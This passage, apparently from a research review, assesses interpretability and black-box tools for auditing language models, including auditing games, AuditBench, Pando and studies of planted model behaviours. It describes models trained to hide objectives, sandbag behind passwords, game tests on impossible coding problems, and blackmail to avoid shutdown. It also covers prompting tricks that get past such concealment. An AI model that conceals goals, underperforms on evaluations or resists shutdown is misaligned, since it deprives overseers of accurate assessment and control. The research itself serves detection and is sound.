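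The two features differ in which later features they influence. The researchers rank these later features by the fixed weight connecting each one to the earlier feature, adjusted for how the two are active together on real text. The feature with no effect mainly influences features for the colour codes used in web design, while the other influences features for naming colours, including one that makes the model say "green". So the first feature should matter for a question about colour codes, and suppressing it does change the model's answer from the code for green to the code for blue.

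The researchers then assembled ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature affected the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the features in each group from their descriptions. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and guessing gives 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Text that activates it | 0.457 |
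| The same, plus the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Activating text, plus later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of five, the improvement from 0.457 to 0.355 moves the right feature from an average position of 2.8 to 2.4. The gain is small and so was the test, and Anthropic asks readers to treat the result like one shared at a lab meeting. It is still a reason to be wary of the usual descriptions, which were barely better than guessing.

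The method gave a more striking result in a realistic test where Claude Haiku 4.5 could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. The researchers had several features related to desperation. Only one led to later features about acting on desperation, and it was also the only one for which strengthening it made the model blackmail someone. The method would therefore save an auditor from monitoring the wrong feature. But the auditor must already suspect desperation and have a scenario in which it matters, so the method is useful only towards the end of a search.

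### Averaging over a whole turn

Once an auditor has a suspicious transcript, its length becomes the difficulty. If a sparse autoencoder keeps 128 active features at each token, a reply of 500 tokens produces 64,000 activations to examine. Many of them, as Anthropic's June update puts it, are "boring", because they concern syntax or particular words. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, average the residual stream over a whole turn of a conversation before training the autoencoder:

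x̄ = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) ÷ n

Each turn then has about 128 active features, regardless of its length. Details that vary from word to word mostly cancel out, while lasting properties such as topic and tone remain.

In one example from a collection of chatbot conversations, the assistant wrongly said that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. When the researchers ran this reply through Qwen 2.5 7B, the ordinary autoencoder's strongest features concerned digits and arithmetic. The turn-averaged version had a feature for incorrect answers to this kind of puzzle, which is what an auditor would want to know.

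Der and colleagues also compared turn-averaged features with the features that were strongest at any single token, using 2,000 turns and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. The judge rated the averaged features as the more complete description of a turn 80% of the time, though it was comparing them with a summary of the turn's general characteristics, which somewhat favours averaged features. When it had to use the features to pick the right turn out of ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with the averaged features and 95% of the time with the others.

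Averaging also makes attribution graphs of long conversations possible. In one 14-turn conversation, a model first refused a user's requests, then complied, and finally began repeating itself. The researchers pruned the graph from 7,239 nodes to about 1,300. They then traced a path by hand from the repetition back to a feature for attempts to override safety rules, and from there to nuclear weapons. The ordinary features led back to "JSON" and the names of chemicals.

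Averaging activations over a turn can miss a problem that doesn't last for much of the turn. A signal of strength 10 at one token in a reply of 500 adds only 0.02 to the average, so an auditor could easily miss the trigger for a backdoor. Using each feature's strongest activation at any token would work better for that kind of problem. Averaging also shortens the list of features for each transcript but doesn't reduce the number of transcripts. An auditor would need 30,000 prompts for a good chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000, and even one reply to each would leave 3.8 million feature activations to examine.

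## Do these tools help human auditors?

A shortlist of components helps an audit only if the person reading it reaches the right conclusion. The most realistic test is an auditing game, in which one group plants a behaviour in a model and another tries to find it without knowing what it is. These games take many hours of expert work, so only a few teams have played them. User studies take less work and involve more people, but their tasks are usually much easier than an audit.

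### Early tests on image models

Researchers first studied this question with image classifiers, which can learn shortcuts, such as diagnosing arthritis partly from a hospital's tag on the X-ray. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. About half had trained a machine-learning model before.

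Participants saw the model's predictions, either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation, and answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned only one of the two groups about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
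| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Highlighted parts of the image | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Importance of named concepts | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw explanations were less willing to recommend the faulty model, but their median answer was only neutral. People who saw the influential training images also rated the sound model lower, so the images may simply have made them more doubtful. Only people who had both a warning and the concept scores rejected the faulty model, and those scores cover only concepts that somebody has thought to test. Highlighting could also suggest a fault that wasn't there. In separate measurements, it often marked a hospital tag as important even when the model ignored the tag.

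A reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), measured how far the explanations of faulty models differ from those of normal models, and argued on that basis that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. An auditor would need a normal model for comparison to use these differences, and the same requirement is the main limitation of model diffing.

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could find 12 triggers planted in an image classifier. One trigger made the classifier label pictures containing a fork as cicadas. Nine tools generated or selected images meant to resemble each trigger, and people tried to pick the real trigger from eight options. A separate group of 100 people saw each tool's images, and another 100 saw the images from all nine. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and no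 single tool helped people choose correctly more than half the time. No tool worked for triggers that changed the style of the whole picture.

In one comparison, Casper and colleagues tested a way of choosing components. They doubled the activations of inner neurons and, for each wrong label, selected the ten neurons that raised its score most. Images of what these neurons respond to helped people less than images made for the wrong label's output neuron. The researchers suggest that several neurons usually recognise a trigger together, and that pictures of individual neurons include distracting material. A reasonable causal ranking therefore still selected poor components to examine, even though the researchers had already told each tool which label to investigate.

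### Four teams and a hidden objective

Later games with language models followed the example of *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. They first taught a model about errors in the reward models that score answers during training, then trained it to exploit some of these errors. The model also exploited errors it had never been rewarded for exploiting, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores. Sheshadri and colleagues add that the model was trained further to conceal this objective.

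Four teams investigated the model without being told its objective, and three identified the objective. The three successful teams had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send prompts and read the replies. Successful methods included examining sparse-autoencoder features, searching the training data and using prompts designed to get past the model's concealment. One prompting method from the study makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. This can reveal the objective because a model may have learned to hide it only when answering as the assistant.

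The result is encouraging, but it does not show how much access to the model's internals helped. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, while the fourth had neither, and the data alone might have been enough. The researchers had trained the model on documents describing the scoring errors, so a team that found those documents could work out much of the answer without looking at any activations. To separate the two contributions, the researchers would also have needed some teams with only the weights and others with only the data.

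Four teams are also too few for a firm conclusion about access. Even if access made no difference, there would be a one-in-four chance that the one team that failed was the team without it.

### Looking for models that underperform

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked auditors to detect sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test. Sandbagging could lead a developer to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which scored below their real ability on at least one test. The red team could restore the missing performance with a password, which proved that these models still had the ability. The other three models were harmless, though some had odd habits. The earlier game had no harmless models, so its teams could not falsely accuse one.

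A blue team of similar size estimated the probability that each model was sandbagging. To win, it had to give both sandbagging models at least 90% and every harmless model no more than 50%, with evidence that the referee found clear. The team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations. It then had another 80 person-hours in which it could also train the models.

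| Model | Truth | Estimate before training access | Estimate after training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Calling all five harmless would have been correct for three. As Taylor and colleagues point out, the rules probably encouraged extreme estimates, but the team still misclassified most of the models. In the first phase, it concluded that only Cedar was fit for deployment.

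The black-box methods caused most of these mistakes. The team looked for prompts that improved a model's score, expecting larger gains from sandbagging models, but harmless models often improved just as much. One model, Yew, was a copy of a small model the team already had as a trusted reference, with extra layers that did nothing. The team expected Yew to be more capable and mistook its ordinary failures for deliberate underperformance.

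The white-box evidence was better, but the team did not trust it. It had trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to distinguish a model told to be honest from one told to be dishonest. Cedar's deception scores were high on many tests, both in absolute terms and compared with the trusted model's. The team still put the probability that Cedar was sandbagging at 25%, because it could not be sure what the probes had learned to detect and they also gave false alarms on harmless behaviour.

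Some of these problems were avoidable. Maple looked suspicious partly because the team had compared its scores with those from a small set of ordinary conversations, and the difference disappeared with a larger set. A simple check did protect the team from one bad probe. When the team told Oak to underperform, Oak's deception scores did not rise as they should have, so the team ignored those scores.

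Training was the most useful method. The team trained a model on one correct answer to a test question and measured how much its score on that test improved. Cedar improved so much that the team reversed its judgement. The same method would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points on the test where it was sandbagging, but the team ran out of time to try it. Harmless models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, so the team kept suspecting it.

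This method requires access to the weights, but the auditor does not have to examine or understand any components. Its success supports giving auditors more than black-box access, but does not specifically support giving them interpretability tools. Taylor and colleagues also found the method more reliable for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. They recommend that developers train models on the relevant tests in any case, since this recovers hidden ability whether or not the model hid it deliberately.

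### Sparse autoencoders after the game

The blue team did not use sparse autoencoders, because training one for each model would have taken too long. After the game, Taylor and colleagues tried a public autoencoder for Llama 3.3 70B, the model the red team had used to make both Cedar and Oak. They ranked its features by how strongly and how often each was active on the tests. The top features included some for programming errors, hedging and refusal, which might have made an auditor suspicious.

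One of the more relevant features, described as the assistant acknowledging that its information might be wrong, was not among the top ones. It stood out only when the researchers compared Cedar's activity on the tests with its activity in ordinary chat, and its strength was only weakly related to the amount of sandbagging. The ranking could also have produced a false alarm. On the same tests, the top feature in the original Llama model was for explaining why it could not fulfil an unethical request, although the model had not refused anything.

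The researchers could not agree on how much the autoencoder would have helped, because they already knew which models were sandbagging when they examined the features.

### How far the games generalise

The difficulty of an auditing game depends heavily on the models used. In a trial round with simpler models, the same institute's blue team had only 40 person-hours, yet it caught one of two sandbagging models and made no false accusations. The red team made only a token effort to win that round, but in the final game it designed its models to defeat the auditors. This is a reasonable test for a malicious developer, but it may understate how well auditors can find problems that arise by accident.

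Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that results can vary with how researchers trained the behaviour into a model, and that it is unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours also help with those that develop naturally. In Taylor and colleagues' final game, both sandbagging models also came from the same Llama model.

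### What users learn from the interfaces

User studies test whether people can understand what a tool shows them. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) describes a web application built for people without specialist training. Its charts show which input words influenced the output, which kinds of task an internal state resembles, and how learned features pass information through the model. A second language model writes an explanation of each chart.

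Eidt and Feldhus tested ELIA on 18 undergraduate computer science students, most of whom had little or moderate experience with language models. In sessions of about an hour, the students explored the three kinds of analysis and answered three multiple-choice questions on each. Novices got 95% of the questions right, intermediate users 98% and experts 100%. They found no significant correlation between experience and score, and concluded that the system had reduced barriers to understanding.

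The study offers little support for that conclusion. Nobody answered the questions without ELIA, or with the charts but not the explanations, so the questions may have been easy. The measured correlation with experience was 0.30, but with only 18 people the true value could plausibly be from about −0.2 to 0.7, so experience might matter quite a lot.

The students' comments are more useful. They found the heatmaps of influential words confusing and the main circuit graph overwhelming, and they often relied on the person running the session for context. They preferred a three-dimensional map of tasks and a view that let them explore a small part of the circuit. The written explanations should also be read with some caution, because when ELIA checked their claims against the underlying data, 23 of the 204 claims about heatmaps failed. Some of these checks depend on the same language model that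 wrote the explanations.

In Lincroft and colleagues' study of PatchLens, the browser tool for activation patching, the comparison group used another interactive tool, Transformer Explainer. The 32 PatchLens users answered an average of 7.44 of 13 questions correctly, compared with 8.66 for the 29 Transformer Explainer users. The true difference could plausibly be anything from 2.8 fewer correct answers with PatchLens to 0.3 more. PatchLens users rated their own understanding slightly higher despite their lower scores. This difference was also inconclusive, but it is a reason not to judge a tool by how well its users think they understand the model.

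An earlier workshop with 13 philosophy graduate students shows where non-specialists struggle. One student used the logit lens on a model that was given the pairs "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress" and asked to complete "pilot". Several middle layers ranked "steward" highly, but the final layer's top prediction was "co", presumably for "copilot". This suggested a gender stereotype, but the student did not know how to draw a general conclusion from it. Another student produced more graphs than they could read. Both found it easy to think of a question and write a prompt, but much harder to design a series of tests and choose which results to examine, which are the main tasks in an audit.

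These interfaces may also increase users' trust. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people to write instructions for an emotional-support chatbot. One group saw a chart of traits predicted from the model's activations, such as empathy, toxicity and sycophancy (the tendency to flatter and agree), while a control group saw no predictions. People who saw the chart trusted the chatbot more, but they did not revise their instructions any more often.

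Karny and colleagues also report that participants misjudged 11 of 15 traits, but they measured these errors against the activation scores, not against what the chatbots later said. The scores were unreliable for some traits. When the researchers generated instructions with different intended levels of each trait, those levels explained at least 73% of the variation in the scores for empathy and toxicity, but only 34% for hallucination, the tendency to make things up. If a chart like this makes people trust a chatbot more, some of that trust may be unjustified.

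This fits a wider pattern in the research that Lincroft and colleagues review. People who see an image with highlighted areas often assume that those areas caused the prediction, even when the model does not rely on them. Machine-learning practitioners also trust explanations too much and use them for purposes the methods do not support.

Studies with experts avoid some of these misunderstandings, but they are usually small. *ConceptViz* (2025) tested its tool for exploring sparse-autoencoder features on 12 computer science students. All had taken part in language-model research, and most already understood sparse autoencoders well. Their opinions can help improve the interface, but they are little evidence of how an auditor without that background would manage.

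### Do interfaces make inspection faster?

Tufanov and colleagues expected a graphical interface to speed up forming and checking hypotheses. None of the studies above measured how long people took to reach a correct explanation with and without an interface. Lincroft and colleagues mention a teaching tool called TransforLearn, whose users answered some questions significantly faster than readers of a blog tutorial. Those questions were about how transformers work in general, so the result does not show that an interface speeds up the search for a fault in a particular model.

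PatchLens provides some indirect evidence that these tools help auditors. Its users ran 211 different prompts of their own, compared with 27 in the other group, and 21 of the 32 wrote at least one from scratch, compared with one of 29. They also reported slightly less mental effort. An interface can therefore encourage people to try more experiments, although part of the difference arises because PatchLens shows nothing until the user runs a prompt. The extra experiments did not lead to higher test scores.

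In the sandbagging game, a faster display would have solved only some of the auditors' problems. Quicker tools would have helped with the shortage of time, which kept the auditors from training every model. But the auditors already had probe scores that pointed to Cedar and lacked a good reason to believe them, and getting the scores sooner would not have changed that. The time saved might still be useful if auditors spent it on checks, such as the one that exposed Oak's bad probe.

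A direct test would randomly assign auditors to work with or without an interface and record both their answers and their time. It would need far more people than the existing games. If half of all auditors find a planted behaviour without the interface and three-quarters find it with the interface, the test would need about 58 auditors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If each auditor spent 32 hours on one model, the average in the first phase of Taylor and colleagues' final game, the test would take about 3,700 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work for one person.

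Researchers could reduce these numbers by having each auditor examine one model with the interface and a different one without it, since an auditor who examined the same model twice would already know the answer the second time. Half the auditors would use the interface first, and the researchers would vary which model went with which condition. This would account for differences in skill, but auditors might still learn during the first audit what kinds of behaviour researchers tend to plant. Sheshadri and colleagues avoided this problem by using AI agents, which can start each audit with no memory of the last one.

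## Do these tools help AI agents that audit models?

Because AI agents can repeat an audit hundreds of times, researchers can compare how often the agents succeed with and without a given tool. In 2025, Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* introduced an investigator agent that could chat with a target model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. Anthropic tested the agent on the hidden-objective game that three of four human teams had won.

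A single agent found the hidden objective in only 13% of runs, partly because it often fixated on its first hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic found that interpretability tools and searching the training data were both key to success. In one run, the agent used interpretability tools to hypothesize that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by asking questions.

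This result is more favourable to interpretability tools than most later ones, but it comes from one target model, and the researchers had developed the agent on the same game. They also warn that agents sometimes fail where people would not, for example by losing track of a long investigation. A tool that helps an agent may therefore not help a person, or vice versa.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare tools on many models. It has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others, such as praising work only if it is by Anthropic researchers, appear only in particular contexts. The researchers planted each behaviour in some models by training them on chat transcripts that demonstrate it, and in others by training them on 40,000 invented documents that describe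 it. They also trained every model not to admit its behaviour, using a stronger method for half of them.

The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens and then makes ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run counts as a success if any guess is right. Each of the 13 sets of tools gets 16 runs per target, for a total of 896 runs per set.

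One set has only ordinary chat. The others each add a single tool to chat:

- Four are black-box tools. The agent can choose the first words of the target's reply (prefilling), have the target write the user's message (user sampling), have it continue plain text with no chat format (text completion), or read summaries of conversations that Petri, a separate auditing agent, has already held with the target.
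- Three are "scaffolded" versions of the first three. A second language model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs at once, and the agent gets back all the results.
- Five are white-box tools: sparse-autoencoder features, the logit lens, an activation oracle (the model that answers questions about activations), and two kinds of steering. One kind pushes the target towards honesty and the other towards the state it is in when a prefilled reply draws out a confession.

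| Tools | Success on all targets |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The 35.5% for chat alone averages behaviours that the agent nearly always finds with others that it nearly always misses. For example, it found a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs. Scaffolded text completion's lead is also uneven. With this tool, the agent succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents, but in an average of about 31% on the models trained on transcripts. Continuing plain text is close to what the document-trained models did in training, so the tool may simply recover the training documents. An auditor can't count on that if a problem comes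 from another kind of training.

White-box tools helped on only one of the four groups of targets:

| Behaviour planted with | Training against admitting it | Average effect of white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | From 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Transcripts | Weaker | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | Down 3.5 points |
| Transcripts | Stronger | Down 3.8 points |

The last group was the hardest to audit. Nine of the twelve added tools did worse there than chat alone, and none, including the black-box tools, improved on it by more than 2.1 points.

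### What the agent gets to see

The white-box tools show only selected internals, because the raw output was too long and noisy for the agent to use. The sparse-autoencoder tool starts with the 50 strongest features at each token of the 50 generic prompts. Claude Haiku 4.5 then filters these twice, using feature descriptions written in advance. It first discards features that concern syntax or other low-level details. It then scores how well the remaining features at each token fit a common theme, and the tool drops every token that scores below 0.4.

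The logit lens tool uses the same layer and prompts and keeps only tokens where the lens's prediction differs greatly from the model's final prediction. The activation oracle reads layer 40 and answers the same question five times for each token.

The theme filter removes noise, but it favours subjects that take up much of a token's list. If one informative feature appears among 49 unrelated ones, the filter may discard the whole token. Sheshadri and colleagues chose the threshold by testing settings on 12 of the targets. A language model that knew the planted behaviour judged whether the tool's output pointed to it, because running the full agent each time would have cost too much.

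A bigger limitation is that the sparse-autoencoder, logit lens and oracle tools take no input, so the agent cannot choose which prompts they analyse. An agent that begins to suspect a bias about regulation, for example, cannot check which features are active on a prompt about regulation. The scaffolded black-box tools accept a hint and return up to 100 new examples. Part of their lead may therefore come from better prompts, and AuditBench does not show how the three white-box tools would perform on prompts the agent chose. The steering tools did accept the agent's own prompts. Steering towards confessions was among the best white-box tools, but steering towards honesty lowered success considerably.

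### Three cases

One planted behaviour is scepticism about AI regulation, which appears when the user discusses specific legislation. In the model version trained on documents and given the weaker training against admitting its behaviour, the agent found this scepticism in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone, and in 8 when it also had sparse-autoencoder features. The features concerned AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy until the bias showed.

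This is how a shortlist of features is supposed to work, but other tools did better. The agent succeeded in 14 runs with the activation oracle, and in 15 each with scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion. The designers had also tuned their tools on 12 targets, including this one. A single behaviour can also move the averages a good deal. Going from 1 successful run to 14 adds 5.8 points to the oracle's average over the 14 easiest targets, although the oracle also beat chat alone on seven other behaviours in that group.

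In another planted behaviour, the model is given a programming problem that has no solution, writes code that returns the expected answers to the listed tests, and presents it as a complete solution. The right features appeared, but the agents did not use them. One description read "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but agents then asked general questions about puzzles and coding. To see the behaviour, they would have had to set an impossible problem with tests attached. The description identified the subject but not what the model did wrong. It was probably also less surprising than the features about regulation, since many models have reason to represent programming problems.

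No white-box tool helped the agent with the model that praises only Anthropic researchers. With scaffolded user sampling, the agent found that behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The tool helped by producing the right prompt. When the target model wrote messages as a user, it often introduced itself as someone working at Anthropic, and the agent then compared the model's replies to users from different AI companies.

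### Why evidence may not lead to a finding

Sheshadri and colleagues call the difference between a tool's evidence and the agent's success the tool-to-agent gap, and they give three causes.

Agents often underuse good tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never called it. Agents with the plain version succeeded in only about 15% of runs on the document-trained behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably revealed. Agents with prefilling often chose opening words that the target would probably have written anyway. Scaffolding helps because it makes the varied attempts that the agent doesn't.

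A tool can also distract an agent from a method that was working. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of the agents with summaries used their questions to pursue ideas taken from Petri. With the summaries, agents found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but found the concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Under honesty steering, models often reported faults they did not have, and agents followed these false leads.

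Finally, recognising evidence of a known behaviour is easier than working out an unknown behaviour from evidence. The judge in the designers' quick tests knew the behaviour in advance, whereas the agent has to find it among many possibilities. Petri's summaries of one model explicitly described its growing enthusiasm over a conversation, which was the planted behaviour, but agents mistook this for flattery. This problem is not specific to white-box tools, but it means that designers can easily overrate a tool if they already know what its output should contain.

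Readers disagreed about how much the results count against interpretability. One commenter on Sheshadri and colleagues' post on LessWrong, a discussion forum, called the results a meaningful blow to the use of interpretability in auditing, because the targets had been trained only to resist questioning, which the commenter had expected to hurt black-box tools more than white-box ones. Another replied that the results count mostly against today's methods, since researchers have tried few of the many possible white-box methods. The reply is fair, but it isn't a reason for an auditor to prefer the existing tools.

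AuditBench does not penalise false accusations, because all 56 models have a planted behaviour and the agent gets ten guesses. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified three saboteurs and flagged neither of two benign models, but the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal what they did.

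### Asking the model to explain itself

A white-box tool can look useful even when the auditor could have learned the same thing by asking the model. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark to separate what the tools add from what an auditor could learn by asking. They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. Each input has ten named fields. In one scenario the model decides whether to buy a car, and the rule might depend on the colour and horsepower but ignore the other eight fields.

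A third of the models learned to give the true rule as their reason, a third to give a false rule based on unrelated fields, and a third to give no reason. An agent sees ten decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool for the same ten inputs. GPT-5.1 works out a rule from this, and GPT-4.1 applies the rule to new inputs.

Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much any tool can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ · I)

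Here I is the information about the model's next decision that the tool's output adds to the ten examples, the model's own explanation and the new input. If the model has explained its rule honestly and in full, I is zero and so is the possible gain. The table gives the accuracy of the predictions.

| Information added to the ten examples | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
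| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Ordinary gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Asking the model directly worked best when it was honest. Otherwise, RelP, the modified backward pass that also did well at finding circuits, gave the largest gain. The logit lens, features and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

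RelP helped the agent more with identifying which fields mattered than with finding the exact rule. For models that gave no explanation, it raised the agent's score for naming the right fields and avoiding wrong ones from 61.6% to 78.4%. But when rules used four fields, accuracy rose only from 57.2% to 60.8%, because the agent still had to work out the thresholds and their combinations from ten examples.

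To find out why the other tools failed, Zhong and colleagues measured what determined each tool's score for a field. Whether the field was part of the rule explained about 56% of the variation in RelP's scores but only 2% in the logit lens's, where 47% was explained by which field was being scored. The logit lens could therefore give "horsepower" much the same score whether or not the model used horsepower to decide, so an auditor who read the score as a sign of importance would learn only what the prompt contains.

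These results are encouraging for ranking by gradients, but the task suits this method. The agent knows which decision it has to explain, every input calls for that decision, and the possible causes are ten labelled fields. There may also be little more to gain from the same information. An AI research agent tested 78 variants of the auditing agent over about 25 hours, and the best one beat RelP by only one or two points.

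### Behaviour that nobody planted

*Would this change your answer?* tests three activation-reading tools on behaviour that models already had. An automated system ran target models on prompts taken mostly from real conversations, and Claude Opus 4.6 picked out unexpected replies. The system then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B usually gave the wrong range for the results of a function called randomNum. The original input names, "max" and "min", had misled the model. When the system renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 replies instead of 26.

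Each experiment of this kind yields a claim known to be true or false, such as that renaming the inputs would change the behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8 estimated the probability that each claim was true. It saw the conversation and could make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder (which describes activations in prose) or a sparse autoencoder.

None of the tools helped. We can compare agents by the chance that they give a true claim a higher probability than a false one. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, adding a tool changed that chance by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the tool and its settings. Every result was consistent with no effect. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better with the tools than without them. Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings, without success.

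The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but not the connection between them. The natural language autoencoder's output included an explicit causal link for only 0.6% of the claims where the edit had an effect. The rest of its output was often information the agent could get from the conversation. The tools sometimes led the agent to the right answer, but misleading outputs cancelled out these gains.

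The paper contrasts this with planted behaviours, which often show up as something out of place. If a model has a secret word, for example, an agent can look for an active concept that the prompt doesn't mention. The names "max" and "min" were in the prompt, so nothing looked out of place.

The test was narrower than an audit. It included only behaviours that occurred in at least 30% of replies and had causes that an edit to the prompt could isolate. It also excluded patching and steering, because changing the activations comes close to running the experiment the agent is supposed to predict. The result is therefore evidence against reading activations to explain a known behaviour, but it leaves open whether the same tools could help find behaviours that nobody has noticed.

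### How the target was trained

Results on planted behaviours also depend on how researchers planted them. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained three harmless habits into 61 small models: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and two base models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. For each habit, they adjusted the training so that nearly all versions showed it about equally often. Differences in how easily a tool revealed the habit should therefore come mostly from something other than the habit's strength.

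The differences were large, and no training method consistently produced the models that were easiest to audit. However, models trained with the most realistic method were often among the hardest. This method worked the habit into the data that OLMo's developers had used to teach the model which of two answers to prefer.

The researchers then used the 61 models as teachers, training 96 clean copies of the other base model on the teachers' answers. An agent with an activation oracle identified the habit in 41.1% of tests on the original models and 16.3% of tests on the students, though both groups showed the habits about equally often. The rate was 5.6% for students whose teachers had learned from preferred and rejected answers. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that habits are easier to identify in the original models partly because their training text had an unnatural style, which the students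 did not pick up.

Mixing ordinary text into the training data did not reliably make planted behaviours harder to detect. The earlier study of traces from narrow training had found that it made detection harder, but in eight comparisons with the activation oracle, adding an equal amount of ordinary text made detection harder twice, made it easier twice and changed little four times. So a researcher cannot assume that a target is realistic just because its training data included ordinary conversations.

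Planting a behaviour can also damage the model in other ways. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, examined models from both Pando and the lottery study. Some gave the planted answer reliably but repeated themselves in ordinary conversation. Retraining 80 of the Pando models by a gentler method generally restored some of their lost abilities, and the logit lens tended to improve most on the models that recovered most. The logit lens may therefore have done poorly in Pando partly because the models it was tested on were damaged.

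They also planted biases about patients' gender, age and race in versions of Llama 3.1 8B that answer medical questions, and had an agent audit 163 of them. Models with the racial bias, for instance, tended to choose a lower dose if the patient was Asian. All three white-box tools helped the agent find the racial bias, but honesty steering made it worse at finding the age bias. The results also varied with how well a model had kept its general abilities, but not in a consistent direction. Among models with the racial bias, the Jacobian lens showed more relevant words if the model had kept more of its medical knowledge, but among models with the gender bias, it showed fewer if the model had kept more of its ability to chat. Wang and colleagues recommend checking a target's general abilities before using it to judge a tool. This is sensible, but the results are too mixed to give a simple way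 to correct a tool's score for damage to the target.

### Do planted behaviours predict real ones?

Researchers need planted behaviours to measure how often an audit misses something, because they already know the right answer. But the success rates probably overstate how well white-box tools would do on a real problem. Narrow training leaves traces that ordinary training may not, and in the lottery study the more realistic targets were usually harder to read. The test on natural behaviour also suggests that the rates are too high, although the agent had a different task in that test.

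The ranking of the tools is also uncertain. Scaffolded text completion came first in AuditBench largely because half of the targets had learned from documents. A developer who chose tools by the overall ranking would be relying on a mix of training methods that Sheshadri and colleagues picked for variety. They don't claim that this mix matches the problems in real models, so they recommend testing tools on many kinds of target.

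Failure on a planted behaviour is somewhat better evidence than success, because the narrow training should have made the task easier. There are exceptions, because the logit lens can miss something in a damaged model that it would reveal in a healthier one.

### Would stronger agents change the ranking?

Claude Haiku 4.5 is far from the strongest model available, and much of the gap in AuditBench comes from mistakes a better investigator might avoid. A stronger agent would probably call useful tools more often and abandon false leads sooner. If it found a feature about programming problems with tests, it might try setting an impossible problem. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that how designers package a tool may matter less as agents improve.

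A stronger agent would help the black-box tools too. Scaffolding mostly supplies varied prompts, which a stronger agent could write itself, so chat alone might do as well as the scaffolded tools without access to the model's internals. Sheshadri and colleagues observed that agents often called a useful tool only five to ten times before returning to ordinary conversation, which is a failing of the agent rather than of any type of tool.

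Better reasoning also cannot recover information that a tool's output lacks. Pando used GPT-5.1 to interpret the outputs, and the logit lens and sparse-autoencoder features still added nothing. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got no benefit from activation-reading tools on natural behaviour. These are the best reasons to doubt that a stronger agent alone would put current white-box tools ahead.

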